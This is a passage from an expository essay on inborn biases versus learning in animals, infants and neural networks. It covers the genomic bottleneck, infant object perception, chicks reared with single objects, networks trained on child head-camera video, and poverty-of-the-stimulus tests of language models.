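Hinton looked to unsupervised learning to make up for the shortage of labels. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues from the same shortage that most animal behaviour isn't learned at all. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Different species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents.

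Whatever animals inherit has to pass through the genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs, and each can hold 2 bits, for a total of 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 nerve cells, so specifying one as the target of a connection takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. Listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, slightly less than Zador's figure of "six orders of magnitude". He calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

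The calculation shows that the human genome cannot list arbitrary connections one by one. People could still inherit a lot, because a short rule can specify a large structure. For example, "Connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador concludes that the genome contains rules for wiring the brain, and that its limited size may favour rules that are useful in many situations.

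In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how much ability survives such compression. They used a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a larger network that classified handwritten digits. The larger network had about 600,000 parameters and scored 98 per cent after ordinary training. With weights generated by a genome network 322 times smaller, it scored 94 per cent before any training of its own. At 1,038-fold compression it still scored 79 per cent, but shuffling the generated weights reduced its score to chance.

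This shows that a compact description can encode a specific skill, though the human genome would require compression hundreds of times greater. A network that started with the digit weights learned to classify clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, but Shuvaev and colleagues report better transfer in more complex tasks. The information in their "genome" came from labelled digits, so what was innate for one network had been learned in earlier rounds of training. Zador similarly argues that evolution extracts regularities from the lives of countless ancestors. On this view, training a network from random weights has to replace both evolution and individual learning, so comparing its data with a single childhood is misleading.

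Inheritance and learning can also work together. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. Certain brain cells are active in particular places, but the map's content depends on where the pups are. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer to look at them the first time they see them, but they still have to learn individual faces. Zador describes the inherited part as a scaffold for learning.

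### What infants expect of objects

Psychologists test infants' expectations by measuring how long the infants look at a display. Infants lose interest in a display that keeps repeating, and they usually look longer when something about it seems new. A bolder interpretation is that they look longer because something about it seems impossible.

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The infants could have been seeing one long rod or two short ones. Once they had lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had seen the moving ends as a single object. They showed no such preference when the rod had been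 still, even though its ends lined up and had the same colour. At four months, infants apparently rely more on common motion than on continuous contours, the cue that makes adults see Cavanagh's absurdly long horse.

In *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985), Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether infants know that a hidden object is still there. The infants first watched a hinged screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The researchers then put a box in its path, where the rising screen would hide it. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other it swung all the way through the space the box should have filled. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although the full swing was the more familiar movement. Baillargeon reported the same result in 1987 for infants of four and a half months and some of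 three and a half months. The psychologist Jean Piaget had thought that infants only begin to understand that hidden objects still exist at about eight or nine months, when they start to search for them.

Spelke attributes such results to "core knowledge", a small set of inborn principles. One is that objects hold together as they move (cohesion). Another is that they follow continuous paths and do not pass through each other. These principles would give infants an inductive bias for interpreting partly hidden scenes.

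But a four-month-old has already had perhaps 1,000 waking hours to learn. When Alan Slater and colleagues gave newborns the rod test in 1990, the newborns showed the opposite preference. They looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces behind the block. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds could perceive a single rod if the block hid less of it. This looks like gradual learning, but the visual system could also be maturing. In 2006, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that even newborns seemed to perceive one rod when it jumped between positions instead of moving smoothly, so the newborns in the 1990 study may have failed more because they had trouble detecting motion than because they had trouble understanding objects.

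An experiment by Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer (2003) gives better evidence of learning. When a ball passed behind a screen, six-month-olds often looked ahead to where it would reappear, but four-month-olds did not reliably do so. After watching the ball move without a screen for about two minutes, four-month-olds performed much like the older infants. This rapid learning weakens the case for inborn knowledge of how hidden objects move. The infants must still have brought some bias to the task, because they applied what they had seen of a visible ball to a hidden one.

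Critics have also offered simpler explanations of the drawbridge result. Susan Rivera and colleagues proposed in 1999 that infants just enjoy watching more movement. But infants in Baillargeon's control conditions did not look longer at the full swing when no box was in the way. Richard Bogartz and colleagues argued in 2000 that infants who have not fully processed a display prefer to keep looking at what is familiar, which here was the full swing. The control conditions are weaker evidence against this explanation, because adding a box may make the display harder to process. The drawbridge result is therefore weaker evidence for inborn object permanence than its fame suggests. Researchers cannot control everything an infant sees from birth, but they can do this with newborn chicks, and they can train networks on recordings from children's head cameras.

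### Seeing for the first time in childhood

Studying people born blind who later gain sight is another way to separate visual experience from everything else. In 1688 the Irish scholar William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a blind person who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch could tell them apart by looking after gaining sight. Richard Held and colleagues tested a version of this question in *The Newly Sighted Fail to Match Seen with Felt* (2011). Their five participants in India, aged 8 to 17, had been blind from birth until surgery gave them sight.

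Within two days of surgery, the participants examined one toy-like block and then chose the matching block from a pair. They chose correctly 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the sample and then chose by sight, they scored 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some did much better when retested within days.

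The result suggests that people need some visual experience to link seen and felt shape, but very little. The philosopher John Schwenkler has objected that the participants may not yet have seen the blocks as solid shapes. They could have matched two views by comparing flat outlines or other local features, and would then have had no visual impression of solid shape to match with touch. He proposed letting participants move around the objects or watch the objects move.

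Motion does seem to help people tell objects apart. Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues reported in 2009 that three people treated for blindness tended to see too many objects in still pictures, treating patches of different colour or brightness as separate things. They did much better when the objects moved, much as the infants did with the rod. But some visual preferences appear without any practice. Tapan Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children aged 8 to 16 immediately after operations for congenital blindness, using two illusions in which surrounding lines make equal lengths look unequal. The children saw both illusions, which counts against the theory that people acquire them through long experience of seeing depth in pictures or buildings. Unlike newborns, however, all these patients had years of experience with touch and movement, and prolonged blindness may have changed their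 brains.

### Rotation in space and in other dimensions

Adults also bring something to new input, although theirs may come from earlier learning. Online experiments with 558 adults tested whether they could recognise a pattern after it was rotated. Each pattern was a sequence of four stimuli from a four-by-four grid. For one group, the grid was made up of positions on a screen. For others, its two axes were visual features, such as colour and spikiness, or sound features, such as pitch and how fast the tone wobbled. A category was a series of steps through the grid, such as up and right, then left, then down and right.

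Participants could categorize the training sequences by learning the whole two-dimensional pattern, or by attending to a single feature and remembering, for example, that spikiness alternated between high and low. Both strategies worked perfectly in training, where the steps always had the same orientation. Rotating the steps by 90, 180 or 270 degrees distinguished the two strategies, because only participants who had learned the two-dimensional pattern would still categorize the sequences correctly.

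The experimenters fitted models of both rules to the participants' answers and excluded those who seemed to be guessing. Of the rest, 35 of the 41 in the screen-position group used the two-dimensional rule, but none of the 38 in the visual-feature group or the 26 in the sound group did. The screen-position group also performed better in training, so the groups differed in how hard they found the task as well as in how they generalised.

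In the next experiment, participants practised the patterns as positions on a screen and learned which position corresponded to each sound or picture. Afterwards, 29 out of 37 used the two-dimensional rule for sounds and 36 out of 40 used it for visual features. But they had also seen some patterns rotated by 90 degrees, which ruled out most one-feature rules. When the spatial practice included no rotated patterns, though later training still did, the numbers fell to 16 out of 32 and 22 out of 30. In a comparison group that practised with visual features instead of positions before the sound task, only 1 out of 30 used the two-dimensional rule. Many participants in the comparison groups had learned links between pictures and sounds well enough to show that they were attending to both dimensions, so lack of attention doesn't easily explain the difference.

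People therefore learned different invariants from the same abstract pattern, depending on whether they could treat it as a path through space. This is direct evidence of a bias in adults, but it does not show where the bias came from. The participants were 18 to 40 years old and had all spent years seeing and handling objects that keep their shape when turned.

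## What does a network learn from the input of a newborn chick or a child?

The adults who learned patterns as paths through space had decades of experience that nobody had recorded. Newborn chicks are easier to study because they can walk on the day they hatch and need no parent. A researcher can therefore control everything they see from the start and give a neural network a simulation of the same input. For children, the closest equivalent is video from a head-mounted camera, which records part of what they see, but researchers don't control what that is.

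### Chicks raised with a single object

In 2013 the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with screens on two opposite walls. For the first week, the only object a chick could see was a virtual one, shown on a screen, that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Wood used this to measure recognition. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed one the chick had never seen. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more of it near the familiar object than near the new one.

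Thirty-five chicks were tested on the familiar range of views and on 11 new ranges. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that they scored 79 per cent on the familiar range and 69 per cent on the new ones, where guessing would give 50. A chick could not have relied on approaching whichever screen looked most like a remembered image, because turning one of these objects could change the image more than swapping it for the other object did.

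The chicks saw only one object during the first week, so their input was consistent with several rules: "stay near anything on a screen", "stay near these exact images" and "stay near this object, whichever side is showing". Their choices in the second week best fitted the last rule, so they must have had some bias towards it, although a score of 69 per cent is far from perfect recognition.

The way the object moves also matters. In 2018 Justin Wood and Samantha Wood compared chicks raised with a smoothly moving object and chicks raised with one that did not change smoothly. The second group was worse at distinguishing the object from others and at recognising it from new angles. The theorems about the order of frames suggest an explanation, which is that when an object turns smoothly, a learner can treat views that come close together in time as views of one thing. That rule is itself a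 bias, and it works only if the world usually changes gradually.

### A simulated chamber

Lee and colleagues rebuilt Wood's chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick wandered around it with a camera on its head, recording images of 64 by 64 pixels. They trained convolutional networks on 10,000 images of one object from one range of views. The most successful networks learned to give matching outputs for copies of the same picture that the researchers had cropped, flipped or recoloured. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that the choice of alterations also influences the invariant a network learns. This limits the comparison with chicks, because no one makes such alterations to what a chick sees.

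Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, did without this help. They used transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Unlike convolutional networks, transformers have no built-in preference for combining neighbouring pixels. The training target relied only on time. The output for each frame had to resemble the outputs for the next two frames, which covered 300 milliseconds in all, and differ from the outputs for other frames. If *s* is the similarity between two outputs, the loss that training reduces is

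loss = −ln [ (sum of e^(*s*/0.5) over the next two frames) / (sum of e^(*s*/0.5) over all the other frames in the batch) ].

Suppose a batch contains the next two frames and 100 others. A network that gives every pair of frames a similarity of 0.5 has a loss of −ln(2/102), or 3.9. If it raises the similarity to 0.9 for the next two frames and lowers it to 0.1 for the rest, the loss falls to 2.4. To lower the loss, the network has to ignore what changes within a third of a second but keep enough information to distinguish one moment from another, so it can't give the same output for everything.

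After training on 80,000 images, transformers of all four sizes matched or beat the chicks on the researchers' main test, though the smallest scored lower than the others. Untrained transformers did worst, and performance improved as the number of training images rose from 1,250 to 10,000 and then to 80,000. The three larger sizes improved at nearly the same rate, so adding parameters did not increase the number of images a network needed. Transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of a video also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks trained with the time-based target scored 7.3 per cent higher than the transformers, possibly because of their built-in bias towards local patterns.

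Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more "data hungry" than newborn visual systems, but that depends on whether one counts repeated presentations of the same images. The network trained on 80,000 images, which is about two and a quarter hours of experience at ten images a second. The researchers estimate that a brain that learns at that rate and sleeps half the time takes in 430,000 images a day, which would be 3 million in the rearing week. But the network went through its images 100 times, or 8 million presentations. The simulated chick also had an advantage because its program kept the object in the centre of its view as it walked, whereas a real chick has to find the object and decide to look at it.

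### Did the networks take the same test?

A network doesn't become attached to an object or walk towards a screen, so the researchers needed a readout. In the main test, they fitted it with labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of views and tested it on the remaining range. The network itself had been trained on one object from one range, like the chicks, so the readout was fitted with a much wider set of views than the network's own training included.

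This changes what the score measures. The chicks' test shows whether they treat a new view as the object they know, whereas the labelled readout shows whether the network's internal numbers contain enough information for someone who already knows both objects to tell them apart. A network could pass the labelled readout without having learned any rule about which views belong together.

The researchers also fitted readouts to a single range of views and tested them on the other 11. The transformers again performed about as well as the chicks, as did the better of Lee and colleagues' convolutional networks. With the same kind of readout, a convolutional network trained on more than a million labelled photographs beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage points. Using a single range is fairer, but the readout still needs labelled pictures of the second object, which the chicks first saw during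 the test.

Pandey and colleagues also tried a readout without labels. They froze the trained transformer and added a decoder, which learned to reconstruct pictures of the one familiar object from the transformer's output. They then presented both objects and took the picture that the decoder reconstructed with less error as the network's choice. The network chose the familiar object 62.1 per cent of the time over all 12 ranges of views, reliably better than chance. The chicks averaged about 70 per cent over the same ranges, if each range counts equally. So a network can generalise from this input without labels, but the evidence that it equals a chick comes from the labelled readouts. The lower score doesn't show that the transformer learned less than the chicks, because a better decoder might get more out of the same output.

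In an earlier comparison, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Pak and Wood (2021) used rules that choose between two pictures by their similarity to the familiar object, as a chick might. But they trained the networks on both objects from all 12 ranges, 240,000 images in total, and adjusted the choice rules to fit the chicks' behaviour. Their results can help explain which views chicks find difficult, but cannot show that a chick's input is enough to learn from.

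### Practice before hatching

A chick's visual system is active before the chick has seen anything, because bursts of spontaneous activity called retinal waves spread across the retina before birth or hatching. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, simulated these waves with settings for chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of the simulated waves. The transformers were again trained to match outputs that were close in time.

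The researchers then looked for three features of newborn visual systems. When they showed the trained networks lines at ten angles, the early layers gave similar outputs for similar angles. The later layers combined information from larger areas of the image than the early ones did. To test whether the networks grouped objects by shape or by colour, they made 16 objects by combining four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks represented objects of the same colour as more alike than objects of the same shape, but training on retinal waves reversed this in the later layers.

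When the researchers scrambled the order of the wave images, the network didn't develop the preference for shape or the other two features. The images were the same, so their smooth succession must have made the difference. The lack of coloured objects in the waves can't explain the preference for shape on its own.

Pandey and colleagues argue that a general learner adapting to prenatal activity can explain this organisation, and that we need not assume genes play a central role in guiding it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because genes help to build the retina that produces the waves, and the simulator's settings come from recordings of real animals. Retinal waves could therefore let a genome pass on a bias towards shape without specifying connections, much as the small "genome" network of Shuvaev and colleagues passed on a skill with digits. The study did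 not test whether this early training helps a network recognise objects later.

### Learning from a child's camera

For children, researchers have mainly used two collections of head-camera video. SAYCam contains about 400 hours from three children. The newer BabyView contains 868 hours from 34 children aged about five months to three years and from a preschool group aged three to five.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on 200 hours of SAYCam video from one child. With readouts trained on labels, the best networks scored on average about 70 per cent as high as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Other networks, trained to generate pictures, could fill in the rough outline, colour and texture of a partly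 hidden object but had trouble with fine detail. Training on video from the other two children gave similar results. One child's visual experience therefore supports a useful range of visual categories, at least for a readout that receives labels.

Speech could provide some of those labels. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one SAYCam child. It learned to give matching outputs for a video frame and the words someone spoke at that moment, and different outputs for frames and words from different moments. The researchers then tested whether it could choose which of four pictures matched a word. With frames from the same child's video, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its score fell to about 35 per cent with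 photographs of unfamiliar objects on plain backgrounds, so much of what it had learned about the words did not carry over to things outside the child's home.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (Vong and Lake, 2025) examined whether one child had been an unusually good source, using automatic transcripts of the speech heard by all three children. Several kinds of network learned links between words and objects from each child's recordings, although what they learned differed from child to child.

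*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, was much less encouraging. It measured how closely speech in different collections matches what is in view. An existing network, trained on captioned pictures from the web, scored how well each utterance fitted the picture at the same moment, and then scored the pairs again after they were shuffled. The alignment measure is 0 if real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution of scores, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and BabyView only 0.012. With a different scoring network, the scores were 0.969, 0.418 and 0.059.

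Lin and colleagues then matched these collections roughly in size and trained two common kinds of vision-language network on them. They tested the networks on nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using only words from the training vocabulary. Networks trained on captions performed nearly as well as a standard network trained on web data, while those trained on BabyView performed near chance.

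These results don't necessarily contradict those of Vong and colleagues, whose best result came from common categories in pictures of the child's own surroundings. Lin and colleagues' tests included rare words, whole sentences, realistic pictures and cartoons. A network might learn what one family's ball looks like without learning which differences between balls to ignore.

Children still learn words from surroundings like these, so either they use the speech and pictures better than networks do or they have other information. Lin and colleagues favour improving the learning method and have set up a public competition that allows training only on BabyView. But a camera and a transcript omit some of what connects a word to a thing, such as how a cup feels, exactly where the child is looking and much of what the child intends. The alignment score may also be too low, because the scoring networks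 learned from web captions and could miss the connection between "drink up" and a blurred, half-hidden cup. Even weakly matched speech can contain a few moments clear enough to rule out a wrong meaning, but a learner would have to recognise those moments or collect a great many of them.

### The same few cups

Head cameras have also shown that infants see surprisingly few examples of a category. The psychologist Carolyn Mervis kept a diary of what her one-year-old son saw and heard. Most of his experience of "duck" came from three things: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser.

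Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found the same pattern in video of 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. The researchers took an image every five seconds and identified each individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. On average, the object an infant saw most often in a category accounted for 48 per cent of that category's appearances, and the top three accounted for 78 per cent. The share of the most common object ranged from 29 per cent for chairs to 75 per cent for tables.

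Machine learning researchers usually expect a network to generalise better from many varied examples. Infants see few objects but get many images of each, because a cup looks different when it is upside down, on the floor or half hidden by a hand. Ramirez and colleagues linked pairs of images whose overall colours were very similar. The images in a category formed dense clusters of similar views, with some links between clusters. About 20 per cent of images had no links, compared with 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the category labels. They then built small artificial training sets with a comparable mix of similar and dissimilar images, and networks generalised from these to new objects after limited training.

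Repeated views may help because they show which differences leave an object unchanged. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' terms, the cup is content, and its angle and lighting are style. Clusters of similar images could let a learner connect two very different views through a series of intermediate ones. This is better evidence that a learner could recognise one cup across views than that it could learn which objects count as cups. Views of a soap dish, however many, do not show that it belongs to the same category as a live duck. The researchers also measured similarity between whole images, mainly by colour, so some of the clustering may come from images that share a kitchen background.

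### Blurred first, colour later

The order of a child's visual experience may matter as well as its content. Newborns see blurred images and distinguish colours poorly, but their acuity and colour vision improve over the following months. A child who gains sight late, after surgery, starts with sharper and more colourful images than a newborn does.

In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018), Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues tested the effect of early blur by training convolutional networks to recognise faces from sharp pictures, blurred pictures or one followed by the other. Networks that started with blurred faces combined information over larger areas and recognised faces better over a range of resolutions. Fine detail was missing at first, so these networks had to find cues in the overall arrangement of the face, and they kept using those cues when the pictures became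 sharp.

Marin Vogelsang and colleagues found a similar effect with colour in *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024). They tested ten children born blind who had gained sight months or years earlier. Removing the colour from pictures made these children much worse at recognising what was in them, but had no such effect on normally sighted children of the same age. Simulations with neural networks supported the explanation that early experience with little colour prevents a learner from relying on it too heavily.

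Starting with poor images does not always help, however. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong reported in 2021 that networks trained on progressively clearer faces continued to cope with blur, but networks trained the same way on objects did not, because they shifted towards finer detail as the pictures improved. Jang and Tong concluded that blurred vision in infancy is not enough to explain why adults recognise blurred objects so well. An inductive bias from early input can last, but later input can also replace it.

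### Predicting a frame from a tenth of it

Most of the networks above need a labelled readout, but children don't receive labelled examples of depth or motion. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zero-shot World Model, which doesn't use such labels. "Zero-shot" means that the network performs a task without training examples of that task.

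In training, the network receives two video frames taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, each divided into 1,024 square patches. It receives the whole first frame but only a random 10 per cent of the second frame's patches (about 102), and has to predict the rest. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. The first frame shows what the scene looks like, so the network needs the visible patches of the second mainly to infer how the camera and objects have moved. Very few patches are enough for much of this. In a test on 100 internet videos, showing ten patches of the second frame reduced the prediction error by 65 per cent, and showing 10 per cent of the patches reduced it by 90 per cent.

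To find out what the network has learned, the researchers make a small change to its input and compare the new prediction with the old one. They use this method for several tasks.

- **Motion.** They add a white dot to a point in the first frame, leave everything else alone and run the network again. The place where the two predictions differ most is where the network expects that point to be in the second frame.
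- **Depth.** They replace the two successive frames with simultaneous pictures from a left and a right camera and follow points from one to the other in the same way. Near points shift more than distant ones, so the size of the shift gives their order in depth.
- **Objects.** They move one patch of an object in the second frame and keep the corners of the picture fixed, which indicates that the camera has not moved. Whatever else moves in the prediction counts as part of the same object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

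Aw and colleagues trained the network on the 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of a child's waking time. They then tested whether it could identify which of two points in a street scene was farther away. On the test's 103 upright pairs of points, the version with 170 million parameters got 97 right (94.2 per cent), and the version with a billion parameters got 92 right (89.3 per cent), only five fewer. Both versions tracked points between frames about as well as specialised networks trained on labelled examples of motion. In outlining objects, they roughly equalled one specialised network but did worse than another trained on a very large number of human annotations.

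The researchers also trained a network on only the 132 hours recorded by one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months, or less than two weeks of waking time. It performed similarly on most tasks, even when it processed the recordings only once and in order of the child's age, apart from some shuffling within each day or shorter period. One child's surroundings evidently contain enough variety for a network to learn these abilities.

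The data alone don't explain this success. The researchers trained otherwise identical networks on the same video but hid equal parts of both frames. The table gives the results for the smaller version. The motion score is the share of points that the network placed within a set distance of the right position, averaged over several distances. The object score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover.

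| Visible during training | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first frame, 10% of the second | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| 10% of each frame | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| 55% of each frame | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.21 |

The networks in the first and last rows saw the same total number of patches, so their input differed only in which patches the researchers hid. Yet one learned much more about how points correspond between views. A network that sees about half of each frame can often fill a gap from nearby patches in the same frame, but one that sees only a tenth of the second frame has to use the first frame and work out what moved where. The prediction task is a strong inductive bias, although it contains no explicit facts about objects.

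The readout adds further assumptions. The best network in the table scored 61.6 per cent on motion, but 52.6 per cent when the researchers read it by matching patches with similar internal numbers. The readout for objects also assumes that parts which move together belong to one object, as the four-month-olds did with the rod. The network had to learn which parts would move together, but the researchers supplied the rule. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that evolution could have built such readouts into the brain, since they are short enough to be encoded in a genome. Researchers disagree more widely about whether learning machines need built-in structure of this kind.

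The same network also did well on a new test of simple physics, in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table. Given the hand's new position, the child-trained networks predicted a picture closer to the real outcome than to the starting position in at least 94 per cent of cases. This test is lenient, because a prediction can be quite inaccurate and still count as correct. On a stricter measure, the smaller version's predictions closed 77 per cent of the gap between the starting picture and the outcome, and the larger version's closed 84 per cent. V-JEPA 2, the network trained on over a million hours of video, scored 96 per cent on its own version of the lenient test, but when Aw and colleagues trained a V-JEPA 2 network on BabyView instead, it scored only 37 per cent. How much input a network needs may therefore depend on its learning method.

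The Zero-shot World Model does not learn what words mean or which things people group under one name. It can find the edges of a cup but does not group the cup with other cups. When several outcomes are possible, it tends to predict a blurred average of them. It also does not show object permanence, which Aw and colleagues left out of their physics test because it depends on memory. Baillargeon's infants had to remember a hidden box, but this network compares only two frames and retains nothing from earlier ones.

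## Does the speech children hear decide between rival rules of grammar?

Speech that rarely matches what is in view is a poor guide to what words mean. Linguists have argued for much longer about whether speech is also a poor guide to grammar. In 1965 Noam Chomsky claimed that children learn rules that the speech around them leaves undetermined, and in 1980 he called this the poverty of the stimulus. Yang and colleagues break the argument into steps:

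1. A child has to find the correct rule among several possible ones.
2. The speech that the child hears is finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and it doesn't rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children still arrive at the correct rule reliably.
4. A general-purpose learning method has no obvious way to pick out the correct rule from such speech.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that lead them to it.

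Mitchell's argument already shows that a child needs some inductive bias. The controversial part of Chomsky's argument is that this bias must be specific to language rather than, say, a general preference for simple rules.

### Two ways to form a question

English speakers turn "The man will leave" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. A learner could take the rule to be "move the first auxiliary" or "move the auxiliary of the main clause". The two rules produce different questions only when the subject contains an auxiliary.

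| Rule | "The man will leave" | "The man who did read the book will leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Will the man leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Move the main clause's auxiliary | Will the man leave? | Will the man who did read the book leave? |

Linguists call the first-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on the order of the words. The main-clause rule is hierarchical, so the learner must treat "the man who did read the book" as one unit with a smaller clause nested inside it. For someone who follows this rule, the invariant is that the contents of the subject don't affect which auxiliary moves.

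### How rare are the deciding sentences?

Positive evidence shows that a sentence is possible, and negative evidence shows that it isn't. Either kind is direct if it bears on the rule in question, and indirect if the learner has to infer something from other sentences. "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" is direct positive evidence, because the linear rule would instead produce "Is the boy who in the corner is smiling?" A parent who corrected the second version would supply direct negative evidence, but children seldom get such corrections. Sentences in which "he" replaces "the boy who is in the corner" are indirect positive evidence, since they suggest that the whole phrase is a unit in English. A child who notices that nobody uses a certain form has indirect negative evidence against it.

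In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the claim that children lack direct evidence for choosing between the rival rules. They found such evidence in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, literature and arguably speech to children. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that fewer than one in 1,000 sentences addressed to children provide it, which they considered too few. Yang and colleagues later ran a filter for such sentences over 100 million words of text chosen to resemble children's input, and it picked out 0.22 per cent of the sentences. They designed the filter to overcount, so the true share is probably lower.

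Ten million words of this text contain about 1.4 million sentences, so even one in 1,000 would be 1,400 sentences. In the example of the cats and elephants, a single mixed picture ruled out two of the four rules. But speech contains slips and unfinished sentences, so a child can't treat every odd sentence as decisive. The child also has to work out a sentence's structure before using it as evidence. Counting sentences therefore can't show how many a learner needs.

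### What children do

In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children aged three to five put questions to a toy figure, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Children younger than about four years and seven months formed 38 per cent of the questions correctly, and older children formed 80 per cent correctly.

Most of the errors still fit the hierarchical rule. In a typical one, the child put the right auxiliary at the front without removing it from its old place, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" Ben Ambridge and colleagues reported in 2008 that children occasionally make errors that fit the linear rule. So the claim that children reliably find the correct rule holds up fairly well, though finding it takes them years. Even a three-year-old may have heard 10 million words or more, so these tests don't show what children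 believed at the start.

### Networks trained on speech to children

In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 8.5 million words of transcribed speech to North American children. Transformers can use any earlier word directly, while LSTMs read one word at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Neither has a built-in preference for hierarchical rules. Both learned to predict the next word better than a 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four words.

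The researchers then took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six questions from each. Every question began with either "has" or "did" and left out the original "has", the original "did" or neither. They took the question to which a network gave the highest probability as its choice. The choices fitted a fully hierarchical rule 26 per cent of the time for the LSTMs and 27 per cent for the transformers, even when the error that children make was counted as fitting. Choosing at random would give 33 per cent. The most common choice was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which begins with the "has" of the relative clause but leaves out the "did" of the main clause.

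In a second experiment, the networks learned from 10,870 examples to turn statements into questions. They almost always chose the right first word for ordinary sentences. When the linear and hierarchical rules gave different answers, the networks followed the linear rule more often. With some pairs of auxiliaries, though, they usually chose the same auxiliary wherever it stood in the sentence, so a learner has to reject rules about particular words as well as the linear rule.

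These results show that a learner can predict child-directed speech well without finding the correct rule. Yedetore and colleagues think the results favour a built-in hierarchical bias, but they accept that some other general-purpose learner might succeed. Their networks were also trained without intonation, meaning or anything that children see.

### POSH-BENCH

Since 2023, researchers have entered an annual competition called the BabyLM Challenge, in which they train language models on amounts of text closer to what a person hears while growing up. The usual tests of such models cover grammar broadly. Yang and colleagues built POSH-BENCH to test four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for the poverty of the stimulus:

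- **Question formation** is the choice of auxiliary described above.
- **Islands** are phrases that a question word can't come out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding** concerns words such as "herself". One can say "The boy said the girl likes herself", but not "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- **Wanna** can't always replace "want to". "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, although "Who do you want to laugh?" is.

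The test has 4,500 pairs of sentences. A network gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, a measure of how badly the network predicts the words. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

The researchers trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The first three amounts roughly span estimates of what a child has heard by age five. About three-quarters of the text in those three collections was transcribed speech, and the rest was simple writing. For each of these amounts, they also made a version without direct positive evidence about question formation or binding. The table gives the scores of transformers trained on these versions and on the full text at 100 million words. The last column is for a 5-gram model trained on the same 50 million words as the transformer.

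| Per cent correct | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | 5-gram, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
| Wanna | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 74.6 |

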